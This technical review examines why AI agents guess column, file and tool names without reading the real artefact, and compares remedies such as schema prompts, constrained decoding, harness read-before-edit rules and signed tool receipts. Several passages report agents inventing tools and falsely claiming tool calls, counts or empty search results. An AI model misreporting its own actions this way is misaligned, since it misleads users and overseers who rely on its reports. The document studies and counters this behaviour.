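| Version | No tools available | Only an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
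|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised both error rates. A general decline in instruction following doesn't seem to explain the increase, since the reasoning version's score on an instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

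Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more closely linked to the increase than reinforcement learning itself is. But the version that reasoned first also learned the tool tasks much better, scoring 0.45. Its extra errors could come from the reasoning or from having learned more strongly that a tool call is the right response. Comparing two versions with equal scores would help separate these causes.

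Newer models did much better when they had no tools, but often failed when they had an irrelevant one. With no tools, Qwen3-8B invented one in 4.1% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four requests out of 296. With an irrelevant tool available, the rates were 36.2% and 56.8%. Qwen3-32B's rates with an irrelevant tool were 46.6% and 50.7%.

Training can also reduce the problem. The researchers trained the reasoning version further on pairs of good and bad responses to teach it to admit when a tool was missing. Its error rate without tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its score on the tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. They describe this trade-off as unavoidable, but testing one method on one small model isn't enough to show that.

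Inventing a tool is also different from failing to open a file. A model that is too eager to call tools will invent them when it has none, but the same eagerness could make it open more files when it has a tool to read them. These results are therefore good evidence that some training makes models less likely to admit that they can't do something, but not that it makes them less likely to open a file when they can.

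### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could give an agent a table with unusual column names and record whether it opens the file before using any column names. They would call the table `penguins.csv` in some runs and `t4.csv` in others. They would also vary the effort needed to open the file and the penalty for a wrong name.

If incentives matter most, the agent should look more often when looking takes little effort or errors have serious consequences. If false recognition matters most, it should guess more often with the familiar file name, regardless of the effort or consequences. But a model that weighed its chances sensibly would also guess more often about a familiar table, because such guesses are usually right. To separate the two explanations, researchers could measure how accurate the agent's guesses are without the file, then compare familiar and unfamiliar tables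 for which its guesses are equally accurate. More guessing on the familiar ones would point to false recognition. For open models, they could also strengthen the "known" direction and see whether the agent opens fewer files.

Testing whether training tasks cause guessing requires training two versions of the same model, with the same reward for a correct result. One would train on tasks where the usual column names work, and the other on tasks where the names keep changing. If the second version checked the names before using them more often than the first, even in new kinds of file, the training tasks would be a cause of guessing.

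A penalty written in the prompt would be a weaker test of whether incentives cause guessing. Rewards during training might have created a habit that persists even when the prompt penalizes guessing. Granite's habit was easy to change with an instruction to start with the schema tool, but that doesn't show whether the habit came from rewards or from the code it learned from.

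## What makes a model use the real artefact, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce guessing without settling why models guess. They can tell a model to read the artefact first, change what it reads, restrict the tokens it can write, check its output, or block actions that skip a required step. Which remedy helps depends on whether the model had no access to the artefact, didn't open it, or read it but wrote something else.

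### Instructions to read first

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, written for a model from April 2025, recommends reminding agents to keep working until they have solved the problem, and to use their tools instead of guessing when they are unsure about a file's contents or the structure of the code. It also suggests an optional reminder to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result.

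OpenAI reports that the three reminders together raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by "close to 20%". This could be a gain in percentage points or a relative gain. If the final score was the 55% that OpenAI gives for its agent, the starting score was about 35% if the gain was in percentage points and about 46% if it was relative. OpenAI credits explicit planning with a gain of 4% but gives no separate figure for the instruction not to guess.

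Granite provides better evidence, since it answered the simplest database question correctly in every run once the prompt told it to start with the schema tool. That instruction was unconditional. OpenAI's reminder applies only when the model is unsure, so the reminder may not help with a file that looks familiar.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its current guide for developers, offers a stricter prompt for coding agents. The prompt forbids the model to speculate about code it hasn't opened and requires it to read any file the user mentions before answering. But it leaves a similar gap by allowing claims about unread code if the model is "certain of the correct answer". Anthropic does not report any measurement of the prompt's effect.

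When a long document is already in the prompt, Anthropic recommends asking the model to quote the relevant parts before it starts the task. With a schema, the model would list the relevant columns before writing the query. This might help when the model would otherwise follow what it learned in training instead of the schema, but Anthropic's advice is about ordinary documents.

Forceful instructions can also make a model use tools too often. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so wording that got earlier models to use a tool may now trigger unnecessary calls. It advises developers to replace phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" with "Use this tool when", although the read-first prompt in the same guide still has "MUST" in capitals.

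The newest models seem to need fewer instructions overall. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its own coding evaluations. One of the deleted rules told the model to write almost no comments in code, and the new prompt tells it to match the surrounding code instead.

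Anthropic doesn't say whether it deleted any rules about reading files first. If its evaluations score only the finished code, an agent that guesses a name and then corrects it would score as well as one that reads first. The result therefore isn't evidence that the newest models read without being told to. Anthropic also moved the full definitions of some tools out of the prompt, and the agent must now search for their definitions before it can use them. The software enforces reading for these tools, so no instruction is necessary.

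### Supplying the schema

Software can also put the artefact in the prompt. In the Oracle study by Mishra and colleagues, adding a hand-written schema description to the prompt cut the share of GPT-4o-mini's queries that failed to run from 97.6% to 5%. The researchers read 50 of the queries that had failed without the description. Of these, 41 used a table or column that did not exist, such as `ORDERS_SUMMARY`, seven attached a real column to the wrong table, and two used syntax from other database software.

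That database has eight tables, but a company's database may have hundreds, so the software has to choose which to include. The first version of SAL, the researchers' own system, included tables whose keywords appeared in the question. It got 58.4% of the questions right, compared with 62.0% for the full description, because it sometimes left out a table that the query needed for a join. The final version also adds linked tables and supplies the whole schema if the question looks complex. It scored 62.6%, which is not clearly different from the full description's score.

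Selecting tables can recreate the original problem, because the model can't read a table that the software left out. The team chose SAL's keywords with this database in mind and also wrote the questions, so the selection would probably work less well elsewhere. Similarly, the wrong page of a code library's documentation can lead the model to write an incorrect call that it would otherwise get right.

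### Renaming the schema to suit the model

Most remedies try to make the model follow the artefact. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EGREFINE*, do the reverse and change the artefact to suit the model. Their system gives columns clearer names through database views. A view is a saved query that presents a table in another form, here with different column names, without copying or changing the data. The system works in four steps:

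1. A language model looks for column names that could cause confusion. In a toxicology database, for example, a column called `label` records whether a substance causes cancer.
2. The model suggests three new names for each such column, using the neighbouring columns and sample values.
3. The software tries each name with two text-to-SQL systems on sample questions that have known correct queries. It accepts a name only if average accuracy on the questions involving that column rises by at least 5 percentage points.
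4. The software creates views with the accepted names.

In the main test, three text-to-SQL systems, all running on Qwen3.5-27B, answered 2,853 questions about databases with abbreviated column names, such as `cntry` for `country`. The table shows execution accuracy in per cent. "Untested names" are the language model's first suggestions, without the third step.

| System | Original names | Abbreviated names | Untested names | Tested names |
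|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| DIN-SQL | 80.4 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 |
| MAC-SQL | 63.8 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 60.2 |

Two of the three systems did worse with untested names than with the abbreviations. A name that looks clearer to a language model may still lead to more wrong queries. Tested names helped all three systems, but by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. MAC-SQL, which was not used to choose the names, gained the least.

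The gains also depend on the threshold in the third step. With a threshold of 3 or 10 points instead of 5, C3 gained less than 1 point. The questions used to choose names came from the benchmark sets used for scoring, which could inflate the results. However, Wang and colleagues report that gains persisted on unseen questions from BIRD.

In the penguins example, a view could present `beak_len` as `bill_length_mm`, so the model's guess would be correct. The method works only if someone has already written correct queries for a representative set of questions, and a column that none of those queries uses keeps its old name. The method is also meant only for reading data. If an agent reads the team's existing queries as well as the views, it will see two names for the same column, which could create a new conflict.

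### Allowing only names that exist

Constrained decoding acts while the model is writing. Before the software picks each token, it removes every token that cannot lead to permitted text. Arcadinho, Aparício and colleagues (2022), in *T5QL*, used this method to make small language models write valid SQL:

1. A parser reads the query so far and determines what can follow under the rules of SQL.
2. If a table or column name can follow, the software looks up which names the schema allows at that point.
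3. The software removes all other tokens, and the model's probabilities decide between the rest.

SQL normally lists the columns before the tables they come from. T5QL reverses this order, so the software already has the list of tables the query uses when the model has to name a column.

In one example, the model had to join a table of singers to a table of their concert appearances. Without constraints it joined them on `song_id`, a column that did not exist. With constraints it used `singer_id`, and the whole query was correct.

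On Spider, a public text-to-SQL benchmark, constraints raised the share of queries that matched the reference from 55.1% to 65.7%. About 20% of queries were invalid SQL without constraints, and constraints reduced that to zero when the software considered four candidates for each query. A larger version of the model wrote invalid SQL only about 5% of the time without constraints. With stronger models, constraints have even fewer errors to fix, as Claude's results on the ten social media schemas showed.

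Constraints prevent invented names but can make the model output the wrong real name. Suppose a penguins table has the columns `beak_len` and `bill_depth`, and the question asks about length. The model's most likely name for that column is `bill_length_mm`, so it gives "bill" a 73% probability as the first token and "beak" 27%. Both tokens begin a real column name, so the software allows both. If the model outputs "bill", the only continuation allowed is `_depth`, and the query runs but returns the wrong measurement.

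The model may have given this column a very low probability. If it gave `_depth` a 2% chance after "bill", the whole name had a probability of 0.73 × 0.02, or about 1.5%, compared with 27% for `beak_len`. Beam search can reduce this problem by keeping several partial queries and comparing their total probabilities. T5QL's score rose from 65.7% to 68.0% when it kept four candidates instead of one, while the unconstrained model did not improve. Arcadinho and colleagues didn't test whether the gain came from reducing this problem.

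The same idea can apply to program code, but the permitted names are harder to determine. To list the valid methods after `customer.`, the software first has to determine what type of object `customer` is. In languages that declare types, it can do this before the program runs. In Python, the columns of a pandas table may not be known until the program loads the file.

Developers who use commercial models through an API usually can't change how the software picks tokens, but some companies offer limited control. Anthropic's Structured Outputs feature, for example, makes a reply follow a format the developer chooses, and for classification tasks Anthropic suggests listing the valid labels in a tool's definition. A developer could list a table's column names in a similar way. This would work when the model fills in a separate field for the column, but not when it writes a free-form program.

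### Amplifying what the model has read

Constrained decoding needs a complete list of valid names. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs only the text of the artefact. At each step, the model calculates its logits twice, once with the artefact in the context and once without it. The software then combines the two:

adjusted logit = (1 + a) × logit with the artefact − a × logit without it

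The number a sets the strength of the adjustment. The formula can also be written as

adjusted logit = logit with the artefact + a × (logit with − logit without)

The term in brackets is the change that reading the artefact made to a token's score, and the method makes this change larger. Suppose `beak_len` trails `bill_length_mm` by 4 when the model has not seen the schema and by 1 when it has. Reading the schema helped the real name by 3, but not enough for it to win. With a = 0.5, the adjusted difference is

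1.5 × (−1) − 0.5 × (−4) = 0.5

The real name now leads by 0.5, and its probability rises from 27% to 62% if we ignore all other tokens. It takes the lead once a exceeds 1/3. With a = 1, it leads by 2 and has a probability of 88%.

But the method can also penalise a correct name because it was already likely without the schema. As an invented example, suppose the right column is `species`, and the table has another column with the unusual name `sp_cd`. Without the schema, `species` leads `sp_cd` by 3. With the schema, it leads by only 0.5, because the schema makes `sp_cd` much more likely. With a = 0.5, the adjusted difference is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 3) = −0.75, and the probability of the correct name falls from 62% to 32%. A high value of a therefore isn't always better.

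Context-aware decoding also has no effect if the model has not opened the file, because the calculations with and without the file then use the same text. The method requires access to the logits and a second calculation for every token.

### Checking names before the code runs

A check on finished code doesn't require access to the model. SAL's checker first works out which table each abbreviation in a query stands for. It then looks up every column reference in the live schema, with three possible outcomes:

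- The column exists in that table, so the checker leaves it alone.
- The column would exist with the table's prefix, so the checker adds the prefix. It changes `O.ORDERDATE` to `O.O_ORDERDATE`, for example.
- No such column exists, so the checker sends the model a list of the errors and the valid columns and asks for a new query. It does this at most twice.

The 500 questions ended as follows:

| Outcome | Questions |
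|---|---|
| Correct at the first attempt | 276 |
| Correct after the checker fixed a name | 22 |
| Correct after the model tried again | 15 |
| Ran but gave the wrong result | 174 |
| Failed to run | 13 |

The checker rescued 37 questions, or 7.4% of the total. But with the hand-written schema and no checker, the model produced 310 correct queries, compared with SAL's 313. Most of the improvement over the model's guesses therefore came from supplying the schema. The checker mainly made up for failed first attempts, which the hand-written schema seems to have prevented.

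The checker doesn't fully support nested queries or names in quotation marks, and it skips any abbreviation that it can't match to a table, so it can miss invented names there. Running the query on the database would catch them, but only after the database had started processing the query.

### Refusing edits to unread files

A harness, the software that supplies an agent's tools and enforces rules on their use, can check what the agent has read instead of what it writes. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that refuses to edit or overwrite a file unless the agent has read it in the current session. The harness also stores a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, to detect later changes. The agent receives a refusal as an ordinary tool result, so it can read the file and try again.

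After each edit to a Python file, the harness runs a quick check for syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports. This check generally can't detect when the code uses a column that is missing from a CSV file.

The rule covers only the file the agent wants to change. An agent can read `report.py`, edit it, and add a reference to a column in `sales.csv` without opening that file. A stricter rule would require the agent to open every file its code refers to, but the harness would first have to work out which files those are.

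A file the agent has read may also no longer be in its context. When a conversation gets long, the harness replaces older tool results with short placeholders. In some versions the agent can recover the original text, but in 36 of the 64 settings with this option no model ever did. The rule as described depends on whether the agent has read the file during the session, so it would seem to allow an edit after the file's contents have left the context. Fan and colleagues didn't measure whether this led to wrong names.

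They also tested the rule only as part of a full set of tools for reading, searching and editing, which included the checks after edits. They compared this set with a version that offered a plain command line for most work. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full tools | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
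| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 45.4%, $1.72 |

The largest Nemotron model did slightly better with the command line, at less than half the cost. It combined several operations in one command, which the separate tools don't allow. But Mistral scored 23 points lower with the command line, so a model's overall strength doesn't determine which set of tools suits it. We can't tell from this comparison whether the read-first rule helped or hurt, because so much else changed with it.

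When given only the command line, the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, often called tools that the harness did not offer. Fan and colleagues attribute this to patterns learned in training. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 66% of the model's runs ended after such a call. Adding the missing tools fixed much of the problem, just as renaming columns can help with an unfamiliar schema.

### Receipts for tool calls

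A rule about edits does nothing if an agent only describes a file or claims to have completed some work. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes checking such claims against a record of tool calls. The process has four steps:

1. The agent's software runs a tool and creates a receipt. It contains the tool's name, codes calculated from the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as names or dates.
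2. The software signs the receipt with a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't forge a receipt.
3. The model writes its answer and labels each claim as a tool result, an inference or something else, with the number of the receipt that supports it.
4. The software compares the claims with the receipts and marks any that don't match.

If an agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, the software can detect the difference. It can also detect a claim about a tool call that never happened, because that call would have no receipt.

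Basu tested the system on 1,800 written scenarios, of which 1,200 contained a deliberately added error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It also caught 82.3% of inferences presented as facts, relying partly on the model's own labels. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%.

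The system also raised false alarms on 4% of the correct answers. How reliable a warning is depends on how common errors are. If 5% of answers contain an error and the system catches 87% of them, it correctly flags about 4.4% of all answers and wrongly flags 3.8%, so about half of the warnings would be right. The errors in the benchmark were also artificial, and real ones may be harder to detect.

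If receipts stored the full column list, software could also check whether each column name in the agent's code came from a file the agent had opened. The benchmark didn't test this. Receipts can't reveal faulty reasoning or errors in the tool's own data.

### Names that pass every check

Most of these remedies compare a name with a list or a record. They can show that a column exists or that the agent has opened the file, but not that the column answers the question. For example, Granite's query on `ORD_ID` instead of `ORD_AMT` would pass both tests.

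Mishra and colleagues estimate that 60–70% of the 174 Oracle queries that ran but gave the wrong result grouped or totalled the data incorrectly, and that most of the rest joined tables wrongly or had missing or reversed conditions. SAL got 96% of simple questions and 95% of medium ones right, but only 40.7% of complex ones. A better name check can therefore add little once invented names are rare.

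Telling the model that its answer was wrong didn't help either. When a query ran but its result didn't match the correct one recorded for the evaluation, the software told the model so, added hints such as the expected number of rows, and asked for another attempt. None of the 174 queries became correct. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a stronger one might make better use of such feedback.

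A test with a known answer can detect that a model used the wrong column, provided that column gives a different answer. EGRefine uses such tests to choose names, but they cover only its sample questions. In ordinary use, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so SAL uses rough checks, such as whether a total is plausible for the size of the table or whether more than half of the values are missing. These might catch an average age of zero, but not a count of orders from the wrong region.

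### Comparing the costs

The studies measure costs in different ways, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Remedy | Tokens and time | Lost flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to read first | A short addition to the prompt, plus whatever the model then reads | Some models call tools unnecessarily |
| Schema in the prompt | Every supplied table takes up tokens for every question | The model can't use tables that the software leaves out |
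| Renamed schema | About 4–6 hours on one graphics processor for the abbreviated databases | The views are for reading data only |
| Constrained decoding | A parser check for every token | The grammar must cover every query; T5QL's allows only queries that retrieve data |
| Context-aware decoding | A second calculation for every token | It can penalise correct names that the model expected |
| Name check | Under a millisecond, plus a model call for each retry | It can't check queries that its parser doesn't understand |
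| Read-before-edit rule | At least one reading step for each existing file that the agent edits | The agent can't make a blind edit, even a safe one |
| Receipts | Under 15 milliseconds for each answer | Each tool needs its own code to extract facts |

Reading a file costs more the earlier the agent does it, because a harness normally sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If an agent reads a 2,000-token file at step 10 of a 70-step run, the model processes the file about 60 times, or 120,000 tokens in total. At the price Fan and colleagues used for Nemotron-3 550B, $0.50 per million input tokens, this costs 6 cents, compared with an average of $2.33 for a whole task. An instruction that makes the agent read 20 unnecessary files of this size could add $1.20. Replacing old tool results with placeholders reduces this cost, but it also removes the column names from the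 context.

Renaming a schema takes much more work at the start but adds little later. For the abbreviated databases, Wang and colleagues needed about 40,000 text-to-SQL attempts to test the names. If the new names raise accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, users get 1,000 more correct answers after asking 40,000 questions, by which point the testing has doubled the total number of attempts. This could be worthwhile for a database that people query every day, but if someone will analyse a CSV file only once, opening it and copying its header into the prompt takes far less work.

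Retries are harder to plan for, because they happen mostly on difficult questions. Mishra and colleagues report that SAL took a median of 8.3 seconds on complex questions and less than half a second on simple ones, but also that 95% of all questions took less than about 6.3 seconds. Complex questions made up 60% of the test, so these figures can't both be right. The reported saving of 208 tokens per query is also doubtful, because the paper's description of its method defines that measure as the database's estimated effort to run a query, rather than in tokens.
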